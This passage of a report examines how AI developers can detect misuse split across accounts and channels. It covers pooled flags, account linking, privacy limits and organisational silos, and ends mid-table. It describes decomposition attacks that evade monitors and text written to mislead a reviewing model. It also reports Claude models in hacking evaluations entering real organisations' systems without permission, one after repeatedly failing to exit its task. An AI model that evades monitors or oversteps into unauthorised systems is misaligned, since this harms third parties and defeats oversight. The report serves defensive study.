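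Brown and colleagues tested the same idea with hacking. They gave a set of difficult exercises to gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, and it solved none. They then had it supervise several copies of GPT-5.2, a stronger model. Each copy was given one narrow task, presented as ordinary engineering, and was not told the overall goal. Together the models solved 37% to 40% of the exercises. An ordinary monitor almost always caught an attack at modest false-alarm rates when all the pieces were in a single conversation, but caught it only about 20% of the time when they were in separate accounts.

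The exercises came from hacking competitions, which many students enter legitimately. The monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a better one might have detected more in each piece. Real attackers can also be careless. A member of one extortion group described in Anthropic's September report left his server's address and several passwords exposed.

### What pooling adds: a worked example

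Suppose a model runs on four channels, each with classifiers that flag suspicious requests. An honest account gets an average of 1 flag a month on each channel, and an attacker gets 3. If the number of flags follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that happen at a steady average rate, the chance of exactly *k* flags is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!, where λ is the average.

With separate monitors, each channel raises an alert at 5 flags. An attacker draws 4 or fewer flags on one channel with probability e^(−3) × (1 + 3 + 4.5 + 4.5 + 3.375), or about 0.815, and stays below the threshold on all four with probability 0.815⁴, or 0.44. The monitors therefore catch the attacker about 56% of the time. An honest account stays below 5 flags on one channel with probability 0.9963 and on all four with probability 0.9963⁴, or 0.985, so the monitors raise false alerts on 1.5% of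 honest accounts.

The pooled count is also Poisson, because it is a sum of independent Poisson counts, and it averages 12 flags for the attacker and 4 for the honest account. An alert at 10 flags catches the attacker about 76% of the time and is wrongly triggered by 0.8% of honest accounts. Pooling is better on both measures because the gap between the two averages grows fourfold, from 2 to 8, while the typical random variation in each count only doubles.

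Many honest people use just one channel. If they all do, an honest account averages 1 flag across all channels, while the attacker still averages 12. The company can then lower the pooled threshold to 5. The attacker's chance of staying below it is e^(−12) × (1 + 12 + 72 + 288 + 864), or about 0.8%, so pooling catches about 99% of attackers. It wrongly flags 0.4% of honest accounts, the same as separate monitors would in this case. Most of the benefit of pooling may come from attackers using more channels than honest customers do, and a company could measure how many channels its ordinary customers use before it builds a pooled monitor.

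| Arrangement | Alert at | Attacker caught | Honest accounts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate monitors | 5 on any channel | 56% | 1.5% |
| Two companies, each pooling two channels | 7 on either pair | 63% | 0.9% |
| All four channels pooled | 10 in total | 76% | 0.8% |
| All four pooled; honest users keep to one channel | 5 in total | 99% | 0.4% |
| All four pooled, but nobody links the attacker's accounts | 10 on any account | 0.4% | 0.8% |

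The row for two companies represents a developer and a host that each pool their own channels but share nothing with each other. This gives them roughly a third of the detection improvement that full pooling would bring.

Even when detection works well, investigators have to check many honest accounts. In a population of a million honest accounts and 100 attackers, full pooling at a threshold of 10 flags 76 attackers and about 8,100 honest accounts. Less than 1% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers, so an alert justifies further investigation but is far from enough to justify a ban.

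The assumption about honest users is also too optimistic. Pooling flags helps only if honest users do not accumulate them too. A professional who tests companies' defences may draw 3 flags a month on every channel, just like the attacker, and pooling makes that person look more suspicious.

In the last row of the table, linking fails. The attacker has a different account on each channel and nobody connects them. Each account averages only 3 flags against a threshold of 10, so the pooled monitor catches almost nothing. Even if investigators link three of the four accounts, it catches the attacker about 41% of the time, which is worse than the separate monitors. A company that pools should therefore keep its separate thresholds too. With both, it would catch at least 56% of attackers however badly the linking went, and would wrongly flag at most 2.3% of honest accounts if it linked them correctly.

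### How investigators link accounts

Linking usually starts from one account that somebody already suspects. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, such leads can come from the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources. In one case the lead was a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

From there an investigator can look for other accounts that share something with the first:

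- **Payment details.** Two accounts that pay with the same card probably have a common owner or buyer. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, according to Anthropic.
- **Credentials.** A phone number, recovery address or API key that appears in two places is similarly strong evidence, unless someone stole it.
- **Network data.** Requests from one internet address suggest one place, but a university or an office may put thousands of people behind a single address.
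- **Timing.** Accounts that start, stop and change pace together may be under common control. DeepSeek's traffic was synchronised in a way that suggested software was sharing out the work.
- **Content.** The same unusual instructions, repeated almost word for word, suggest a shared template. Software can compare meaning as well as wording by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for similar texts.

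An investigator can combine these clues by multiplying odds. Suppose the odds that two random accounts belong to one actor are 1 to 100,000. A shared network address multiplies those odds by 200, matching hours of activity by 20, and near-identical prompts by 50. Together, the clues raise the odds to 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67%.

The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent, and they often aren't. Two employees of one company share an office network, working hours and a prompt template written by their manager simply because they work together. The three clues combined may then be only slightly stronger evidence than the strongest one alone, which leaves the probability near 0.2%.

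Naming the organisation behind a group of accounts also requires evidence from outside the traffic. Anthropic matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of the company's senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with MiniMax's public product plans.

### When a host owns the account

All of these methods require the investigator to have the records, but AWS keeps the records for Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock. If Anthropic learns that an attacker on its own API uses a certain template, it has to rely on AWS to search Bedrock conversations for that template, and AWS doesn't know what to look for unless Anthropic tells it.

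Some channels give the developer only part of the evidence needed to link accounts. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic can compare the content with its other traffic, but AWS does the billing, so a stolen card used with both companies may be visible only to someone who has both sets of payment records.

A cloud host, by contrast, knows its customers well and may have years of history with them, but it has no record of what the same people did in the developer's app. An account that looks new and unremarkable to AWS might belong to somebody Anthropic banned the day before. Each company could therefore act reasonably on its own records and still let the attacker continue.

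### The harm of false links

Wrongly linking accounts can trigger an alert on innocent people. In the version of the example where honest users keep to one channel and average 1 flag a month, each has a 0.4% chance of reaching 5 flags. If software treats ten colleagues behind one office address as a single actor, their combined average is 10 flags, and the chance of an alert rises to 97%. A company that acted on the alert automatically would cut off all ten. People who share connections, cards or equipment, such as students and the staff of small charities, are most exposed to this error.

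Proxy services make it likely that investigators will mistake separate actors for one, because shared infrastructure may show only that two actors have the same supplier. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because different organisations buy access from the same resellers. One network in the February report ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, some of whom may have wanted only cheap access.

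Stolen keys create the reverse problem, because two actors share one account. In September's report, an extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks, and the political hacker mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. Unless an investigator can separate the two actors' requests, the legitimate customer appears to be the attacker. Closing the account then stops the attack but also interrupts the business of the customer whose key was stolen.

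Even correct links reduce users' privacy. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers at the lab. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* relays one X user's remark that this sounded like a company announcing how easily it can identify its users. The methods that identify a hostile lab's employee would also identify a journalist who uses several accounts to protect a source.

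The Moonshot investigation exposed data from people who had never chosen to use Claude. Moonshot had forwarded their requests to Claude, so Anthropic's investigators found internal code and working passwords from an engineer at a Chinese state-owned enterprise who thought they were using Kimi. Monitoring systems that find patterns without showing people the text can reduce such exposure, though someone usually has to check the findings.

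### Reviewing many sessions in layers

No team can read every session on a large service, so automated systems condense them first. In a typical layered review, a language model writes a few lines about each session, software groups similar summaries, and another model describes each group. An investigator reads those descriptions and opens individual sessions only where something looks wrong. A million sessions might become 5,000 groups, of which a person examines 50.

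Each layer can lose important details. If every layer passes on 90% of the harmful material it receives, three layers pass on only 73%. Summaries are especially likely to drop facts that matter only in combination. A server name means little in one session but could reveal a campaign if it appears in forty. Recording details such as targets, tools and file names in separate fields is therefore safer than relying on a model to mention them.

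Brown and colleagues built a layered monitor that checks requests as they arrive. A standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then embeds the request and adds it to a cluster of similar requests from other accounts, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries. If a request scores fairly high, or its cluster holds enough moderately suspicious entries, a language model reads the related material from several accounts and decides whether to refuse the request. Most requests never reach this last layer, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

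The researchers also spent two months studying how people would defeat the system. Six testers with full knowledge of it made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user identities. Early versions sometimes split one attack among neighbouring clusters, or kept ambiguous material for so long that it caused false alarms, and the researchers changed the design in response. Some testers wrote text intended to mislead the reviewing model, which the monitor caught in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). Any layered review is open to this kind of attack because the suspects write the material that the reviewers read.

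The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) more often than the researchers expected. People developing a jailbreak reused versions of it under different identities, so the monitor had several examples to compare.

### How well monitors with memory work

Brown and colleagues hid distributed attacks in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor with memory caught 81% to 87% of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor without memory caught 75% at a similar false-alarm rate. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor with memory caught 65.8% and the standard monitor 55%, both at a false-alarm rate of 1.47%.

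The gain from memory is moderate, and the standard monitor did better than its poor results on the separate pieces would suggest. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, so a long attack gives even a weak monitor many chances to catch it. In one comparison, memory also sped up detection, cutting the number of harmful steps before detection, measured near the slowest cases, from 37 to 25.

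Real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack, and the advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. A 1.47% false-alarm rate would also interrupt 14,700 conversations a day on a service that handles a million. Companies could tolerate this rate more easily if the monitor queued cases for review instead of refusing requests. The experiment also did not cover channels with different owners, where the monitor might not receive the data.

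Giving a monitor more history does not necessarily help. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) cites a finding by Hills and others about harm from the model itself. An agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes, and monitors that simply received more of the history missed it. Only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught the agent.

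Pramod and colleagues' benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, each limited to one conversation, and tests both whether and when a monitor raises the alarm. In one transcript, an agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, decides to send it at message 25 and mails out the stolen data at message 68. An alarm at message 71 would be accurate but too late to stop the theft. When the user had split up a harmful task, the best type of monitor, which judges the agent's actions, scored 0.95 at separating harmful from harmless transcripts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But all 17 monitor configurations were poor at identifying when such tasks became harmful, even though each task was contained in one conversation. Spreading a task over several accounts presumably makes that point even harder to identify.

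*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the strongest reason for pessimism about linking accounts. Suppose three accounts each ask one innocent question, and the three answers together complete a harmful task. The accounts might belong to three strangers or to one attacker who combines the answers elsewhere. The service's records could be identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can tell the two apart.

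If honest users return to recognisable accounts, a service can still respond by being stricter with newcomers. If honest users also keep arriving as newcomers, they face the same strict treatment as attackers. Multiple channels make this worse because a long-standing customer on one can look new on another. Sun and colleagues prove that if attackers can retry after a refusal, their success rate approaches 100% at any fixed low rate of wrongly refused requests.

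They then tested ten defences on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. The defences were allowed to refuse at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. On types of task new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt.

This result applies to a service that must decide whether to release each answer and cannot link the attacker's identities. Someone investigating afterwards may have a victim's report or a seized server, and many attackers reuse a payment card or a template. Brown and colleagues' monitor works to the extent that attackers leave such traces. Sun and colleagues conclude that a service facing attackers who leave none needs something beyond its request records, such as reliable evidence of identity, a cost for opening new accounts, or control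 over how people use the answers. Billing and sign-in records already contain some of this identity evidence, but they often belong to another team or company.

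## Why separate units do not pool what they know

A contract may prevent a team from getting a record held by another company, but a phone call should be enough to get one from another team in the same company. Yet large organisations regularly miss dangers that several of their units already knew about in part. The best-known study of such a failure found a more ordinary cause than the concealment outsiders tend to assume.

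### Structural secrecy

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's boosters, had warned that cold threatened the rubber seals between booster segments. They advised against launching below 53°F, but it was 36°F at liftoff.

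In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes part of the failure to "structural secrecy", by which she means that an organisation's structure and its relations with regulators keep people from knowing and understanding what goes on in its workplaces, even when nobody hides anything. She found that the NASA managers accused of breaking rules to conceal problems with the shuttle's boosters had broken none. Each unit saw little of what the others did, and specialists wrote in terms that outsiders misread. The usual remedies can also backfire. If a rule sends every report to everyone, people stop reading them, and a summary short enough to read leaves things out.

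NASA had a review process meant to prevent this, in which people from outside a work group challenged its risk assessments before each flight. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, so the reviewers relied on briefings and could question only what the engineers showed them.

On the night before the Challenger launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold weather on a conference call. Thiokol's staff in Utah muted their line to confer, and their managers overruled the engineers. When the call resumed, nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people elsewhere had expected NASA to call off the launch.

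Structural secrecy explains only why outsiders failed to step in. Vaughan gives other reasons why the engineers themselves accepted the risk, including pressure over cost and schedule and a habit of treating each case of damage as a separate, local problem. After the accident, two investigators compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found a conclusive link. The engineers already had the data, but nobody had charted it. A developer that pools its records could fail in the same way if nobody thinks to ask the right question about them.

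### How well the idea fits AI developers

AI developers divide their safety work in a similar way. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one team that forecasts dangerous capabilities, other teams that do safety research, and platform safety teams that monitor use and pass on what they learn. A Safety Advisory Group with members from several functions evaluates the risks and advises the leadership. Like NASA's reviewers, such a group probably depends heavily on what the teams bring to it.

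The comparison is imperfect. NASA's managers had to rely on other people's engineering, whereas anyone with access can search a developer's logs directly. A shuttle launch also brought everyone into one discussion, but a misuse campaign has no such scheduled event, so the units may never have an occasion to discuss what they know. Some secrecy at AI companies is also deliberate, which Vaughan's idea does not cover.

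Vaughan also describes these conditions as common to all organisations. If so, structural secrecy can't explain why one company catches a campaign that another misses. It is more useful as a reason to look for gaps between units before looking for someone to blame.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the lessons of Challenger and other disasters to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified, and that safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and machines. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could miss an attack even if every unit did its job well. Their argument is conceptual, though, and they did not study how AI developers share records.

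The most direct evidence on AI monitoring comes from Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by NIST. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 with 33, 26 and 157 attendees (216 in all, although they give the total as over 250), and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme, working from notes because NIST had not recorded the sessions. About half the people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers. The study is useful for identifying the problems people encounter, but not for estimating how common each one is inside a developer.

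### Different goals and rewards

Product teams usually earn credit for growth, researchers for new results and partnership teams for signed deals, so people who care about safety can still put helping with another team's investigation last. For example, a partnership manager who spends two days helping trust and safety investigate a reseller loses that time and perhaps a client, even if the investigation succeeds and trust and safety closes the case.

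The best evidence comes from social media companies. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) draws on six online workshops held in mid-2022 with 33 content moderation professionals from companies, universities and non-profits. A former product manager at Facebook and Twitter said that company-level metrics such as growth were "in opposition with content moderation". She added that Facebook's performance reviews favoured new features over the hard, essential work of moderation. Blackwell, who has worked at both companies, first approached people she already knew, so the sample may over-represent people who share her criticisms.

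AI companies face at least some of the same pressure. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, participants from frontier companies described a focus on rapid capability development and massive commercial incentives, although they were not discussing monitoring. Attendees at the NIST workshops complained that organisations have little incentive to report incidents.

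Separate goals have some value, because a product team that had to consult every other unit would release very little. But a company can keep them and still credit staff for helping other units, for example by counting referrals in performance reviews. It should count only referrals that contributed to a real case, or staff will send worthless ones. Blackwell's participants described a related problem, that companies find it easier to report how much content they removed than how much harm they prevented.

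### Mismatched identifiers, categories and formats

Two teams can hold records of the same attack and find no match when they search for it, because their records use different identifiers and labels. The app may identify a user by email address, the API by organisation, and a host by a customer number that the developer cannot interpret. A research log may have only the name of an experiment. One team's classifier gives scores from 0 to 1 while another's gives "low", "medium" or "high", and one team files under "cyber" what another files under "fraud".

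Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed systems as a barrier, and one attendee called for a common security and monitoring layer across providers. The fragmentation protects very little, and companies mostly keep incompatible formats because each team built its own system and would have to pay to change it.

Online safety organisations partly solve this problem by sharing hashes, which are short codes computed from files. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes the database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which by early 2024 had over 2.3 million hashes covering 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. A platform can check a file against these hashes without linking its user accounts to another platform's. The method suits material that circulates repeatedly, but it works less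 well for prompts because attackers can easily reword them.

Kelley and colleagues, a team of five, four of whom work at Google, mainly studied how generative AI changes attack and defence. They ran six-hour workshops with 43 experts in fields such as child safety and scams. In their review of the field, they stress that no single organisation can deal with these threats alone.

Inside a developer, a short common record would solve most of this problem. It could list the time, model version, register entry, type of activity, severity and a person to call. To compare phone numbers or payment cards, teams could use a keyed hash, which uses a secret key to turn the same number into the same code each time. Two teams could then find a match without showing each other the number. Anyone with the key could still test guesses, so the company has to guard the key closely.

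Removing names does not make these records anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning by Chan and others that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activities could help someone identify its user. A permanent code for each person would also let a dishonest employee follow that person across every product. The company could limit such tracking by changing the key regularly and allowing matches only for open cases.

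### Channels that belong to no product

A company usually pays for monitoring out of a product's budget. An old API version kept running for one customer, a demonstration at a trade fair or a researcher's overnight agent may have no product manager and therefore no such budget. Each team can reasonably assume that another team is monitoring these deployments.

A data scientist at Twitter told Blackwell that companies let their "surfaces", such as feeds and messaging, solve safety problems on their own, which produced noise and silos. Attendees at the NIST workshops asked who is responsible for fixing incidents and who can act on a finding. User complaints may reveal such a gap, as reportedly happened with the India test.

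Leaving a deployment without an owner protects nobody, except perhaps a researcher who wants to start a small experiment without paperwork. A deployment register already has fields for an owner and an end date, so a company can assign a default owner to any entry that lacks one and let credentials expire unless somebody renews them.

### Too many alerts

In the earlier example of a million honest accounts and 100 attackers, pooling four channels produced about 8,200 alerts. If those arrive in one month and each takes 20 minutes to check, the company needs 17 full-time reviewers. Separate monitors would produce about 15,000 alerts and require 31 reviewers, so pooling can reduce the work. But a company that runs both systems to guard against linking errors could face around 23,000 alerts and need 48 reviewers. With ten reviewers, it would check about a fifth of those alerts.

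NASA's reviewers had this problem with reports on shuttle parts. Rao and colleagues found concern about the cost of monitoring and the difficulty of hiring qualified people, but they did not measure how many alerts staff ignore. Experienced staff also leave. One of Blackwell's participants said many people on some of Facebook's safety teams lasted no more than a year, and they presumably took their memory of old cases with them.

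More reviewers would help, but a company should first merge alerts about the same activity and rank the rest by potential harm. Reviewers should also read a small random sample from the bottom of the list, because otherwise nobody would discover that the ranking was wrong. One benefit of limiting alerts is that fewer strangers read honest customers' conversations.

### Access limits on sensitive logs

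People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and businesses paste in their source code. A developer has good reason to let very few employees read these conversations, even though the limit slows an investigator who does not know which account's records to request.

Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of abusing it or having their password stolen. If four separate stores are each open to 50 different people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, assuming the risks are independent. A typical leak exposes one store. If the company merges the stores and all 200 people keep their access, the chance is still 18%, but a leak exposes everything. If it merges the stores and limits access to 50 people, the chance falls to about 5%, though any leak is four times as large as a leak from one separate store.

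The number of readers therefore matters as much as the number of stores. Even with few readers, one large store is a more attractive target for outside attackers, and a mistake in its settings could expose every channel at once. These dangers seem serious enough that a developer should not copy all conversations into one place just for convenience.

An alternative is to leave the records where they are and query them there. An investigator asks how many accounts on each channel used a certain template, and each system returns a count. A second person has to approve before anyone opens the text, and a log records who opened it. This approach loses some detail. Rao and colleagues cite the developers of Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying patterns of use, on the trade-off between privacy and granularity.

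### Customer contracts and data-protection law

A developer may have promised a customer that it will use the customer's data only to provide the service. An internal rule that encourages sharing cannot cancel that promise.

Data-protection law can impose a similar limit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and forbids later use incompatible with those purposes. Whether a new purpose is compatible depends partly on how closely it relates to the old one, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the people concerned. The rule has no general exception for sharing between teams in the same company.

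The developer's freedom to pool data also depends on the channel. For a consumer app, the developer usually decides what it will use the data for and can state from the start that this includes looking for abuse. For a business customer, the developer often acts as a processor, handling personal data on the customer's instructions. Combining that customer's logs with other customers' for its own investigation may exceed those instructions.

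Rao and colleagues quote Pratt and Tanjaya's warning that activity logs may contain personal data "which cannot legally be shared without consent", and that commitments to enterprise customers may also block sharing. The point about commitments seems right, but the point about consent would be too broad as a general rule in Europe, because consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for using personal data. Another is legitimate interests, and the GDPR's recitals recognise fraud prevention and network security as possible examples. A company that relies on this ground has to show that the use is necessary and that people's own interests do not outweigh the company's.

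The best argument for strict purpose limits is that a store of everyone's conversations may be put to other uses after an investigation. The sales team may want to know which customers are unhappy, researchers may want training data, and the police may arrive with a warrant. A patient whose hospital uses the model hasn't agreed to any of this and probably doesn't know that the store exists.

Before collecting data, developers can name cross-channel abuse detection as a use of the data in contracts and privacy notices, and bar other uses of the pooled records. They should also question a general answer that "legal won't allow it". One of Blackwell's participants described pushback from lawyers on projects that could have had a huge impact. The lawyers may have been right in those cases, but lawyers should say which rule or promise applies to which data, because the answer may differ between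 an account number and a conversation.

### Unreleased models and partner deals

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to the company, reported that OpenAI had tightened its control of sensitive information (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft*, 2025). The Decoder describes one of the measures, "information tenting", which lets employees access only the projects they have specific clearance for.

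Units have good reasons to keep unreleased models secret. Someone who steals the weights can run the model indefinitely, and an early leak can ruin a partner's deal. But a trust-and-safety analyst who doesn't know that a model exists cannot ask whether it was behind a strange report.

The analyst rarely needs the confidential details. A register entry could read "unreleased version, safeguards against hacking turned off, call this number" without naming the partner or describing what the model can do. Each confidential project would also need one cleared person to receive safety signals from outside it. The restriction on sharing information should end automatically when the project becomes public, since few people will remember to lift it.

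### One case under three arrangements

Companies can organise monitoring in several ways, and nobody appears to have compared them in a controlled study at AI developers. An invented case makes the differences easier to see. It again involves Heron 3.1, which the public reaches through the developer's app and businesses reach through a cloud host. In one week, three units each learn something:

- On Monday a researcher finds that Heron will write commands for industrial pumps if the request looks like a maintenance report. She records it as a weakness to fix in the next version.
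- On Wednesday trust and safety receives two weak flags on an app account whose user is asking how water companies protect their pump controllers.
- On Friday the host emails a partnership manager. One of its customers has set off the hacking classifier 11 times with text that resembles maintenance reports, and the host wants to know whether this is a familiar problem.

The attacker plans to shut down a water company's pumps three weeks later.

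A central monitoring team receives signals from every channel and can search them together, so no other unit has to recognise that its clue matters. At its best, this is the fastest arrangement. On Friday afternoon an analyst searches for "maintenance report", finds the researcher's note and the app account, and warns the host that evening.

Relying on a central safety team typically fails because the team knows only what reaches its systems. Logs arrive automatically, but a partnership manager's email probably doesn't, and a research note may be in a project the team cannot open. The team's analysts may also be too far from customers to know that real water engineers ask about pump controllers every day. Other units may come to think of safety as the central team's job and stop mentioning things that look odd. If the team has broad access to conversations, that access also creates the privacy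 and insider risks of a single large store.

Each team keeps its own records, but all teams use the same categories and open cases in one system. If three new cases are marked "industrial control", for example, the system shows them and alerts their owners. Each owner then searches the records they already have permission to read, so no conversation has to leave the store where it is kept. The app team can also tell an engineer from an attacker better than an analyst outside the team could.

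A shared case system works only if people open cases. The researcher may not open one because she thinks she has found a flaw in a model and doesn't realize that someone may already be exploiting it. Trust and safety may close two weak flags without opening a case. The partnership manager's case is then the only one in the system, and it looks like one host's minor problem. Lowering the threshold for opening a case would bring in the missing clues, along with thousands of useless ones. Even when all three cases appear, each owner may wait for another to lead, so the company needs a rule, such as making the first owner responsible until someone else accepts the case.

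An independent internal audit team, outside the product, research and partnership units, examines how those units handle risk and reports to the board. At the end of the quarter, the auditors sample the host's email and ask what happened to it. They learn that the manager forwarded it to an engineer who was on leave, and that no host has a reliable way to send signals to trust and safety. No operating team had a reason to ask, though the answer could expose a problem affecting every host.

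By then the attacker has shut down the pumps, so an audit is a poor way to catch a campaign in progress. Auditors who examine only what the units show them also have the same difficulty as NASA's reviewers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) deals with outside reviewers, but two of its concerns also apply here. Reviewers may have incentives that compromise their objectivity, and employees may stay silent because they expect nothing to change. Kroll and colleagues add that organisations can come to treat risk management as an end in itself. An audit that checks only whether every form is signed could pass all three units in this case.

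For most developers, the shared case system is probably the best base because it requires moving the fewest private conversations. For the gravest harms, developers could add a small central team that can send searches to every channel but has no standing access to the text. Auditors could then test both by planting three harmless clues like the ones above in different units and counting the days until someone connects them. The researcher's clue would be a particularly good test because she does not regard her work as a channel.

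## Research use and outside evaluators

Experiments and tests can affect real systems, although few researchers or evaluators think of them as deployments. In 2026, agents meant to attack only simulated networks reached the computers of real organisations. Anthropic took months to discover that its models had done this, even though it had the evidence in its own records.

### Why product monitoring misses these channels

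Developers usually run their newest models internally before release, and some models are never released. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that much of the work relied on unreleased models, the latest of which finished training in September or October 2026. Anthropic has no plans to release one of them, Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. User complaints reportedly exposed the GPT-4 test in India, but there will be no such complaints about a model that never has outside users.

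Evaluators often get access to models with reduced safeguards, which thieves would also value. METR (2026) sorts the data and credentials it handles into four levels of sensitivity. It puts keys to unreleased models and keys to models without production safeguards in the second-highest level, below secrets such as a developer's training methods.

Hacking tests also encourage risky behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that these tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. If a model does something once in 20,000 runs, a researcher watching a few runs will almost certainly miss it, but it should happen about seven times in 140,000 runs.

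Developers build most of their monitoring for their products, so other channels can go without it for a long time. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' 133 million chats with Claude, The Next Web reports. Anthropic disclosed this in its Risk Report, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a blog post on the report, says the company had not noticed the gap earlier. Classifiers that aren't running flag nothing, so anyone judging channels by their number of flags would have thought this one unusually safe.

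### Anthropic's disclosure of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own past hacking evaluations. It published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

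The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret information on another machine in a made-up network. Irregular, an Israeli start-up, supplied the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have internet access, and neither company knew.

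Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online. In six of them, Claude entered the systems of real organisations without permission. Four were runs of one exercise by Claude Opus 4.7, and all four entered the same organisation's systems, including a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model each broke into a different organisation in one run. The earliest incident was in April.

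Anthropic moved quickly once it began its review on Thursday 23 July, and it stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. By Friday it had identified all three incidents, and on Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. By the time it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Unlike misuse campaigns that attackers split among many accounts, this failure could be detected from a single record. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model's written reasoning eventually acknowledged that the system it was attacking was real. Anthropic had those transcripts and needed a person or program to read them, but it did not need anyone else's data to understand them.

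Pooling information could have helped earlier. Anthropic knew what its prompt told Claude about the internet, and Irregular could check how its machines were set up. Comparing the two would have taken a few minutes and required no access to anyone's conversations. Each company presumably thought the question was settled.

Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the review covered runs going back months. Anthropic calls the review proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained, but without the Hugging Face case the company might have taken much longer to find its own incidents.

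### The case the first review missed

The July review was also incomplete. Anthropic explained on 9 September that it had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and discovered a fourth incident among them. This incident dated from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and brought the total to seven runs.

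SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model in the January run accidentally made the exercise impossible, then tried eight times to exit and could not. It then looked for other ways to finish and reached an outsider's machine. A monitor that alerted someone whenever a model repeatedly tried to abandon a task might have caught this run before it did any harm, and it would not need to recognize hacking to do so.

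Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, logs of agents working for other agents, and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of "similar or worse severity", though there may have been milder ones.

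The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could search on this scale. That may be true of the full search, but the January case turned up in a much smaller one. Anthropic had missed it because its list of relevant runs was incomplete. A deployment register that recorded each test environment's network access, and when someone last checked it, would have given the July reviewers a better list to start from.

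### How much a sample can find

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran. For the rest, it generally used automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has not disclosed the sample size.

A random sample of share *s* catches at least one of *r* affected runs with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*r*, as with the sampled sessions in the hypothetical loan to a laboratory. For the six runs that Anthropic reported in July, the probability is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%, with a 1% sample and 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, with a 10% sample.

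Finding all three incidents is much harder. One incident had four runs, so a 10% sample includes at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The other two had one run each, and the sample includes each of those runs with probability 10%. The probability of finding all three incidents is therefore 0.34 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.3%.

| Share reviewed | Runs to review, of 141,006 | Chance of catching at least one affected run | Chance of finding all three incidents |
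|---|---|---|---|
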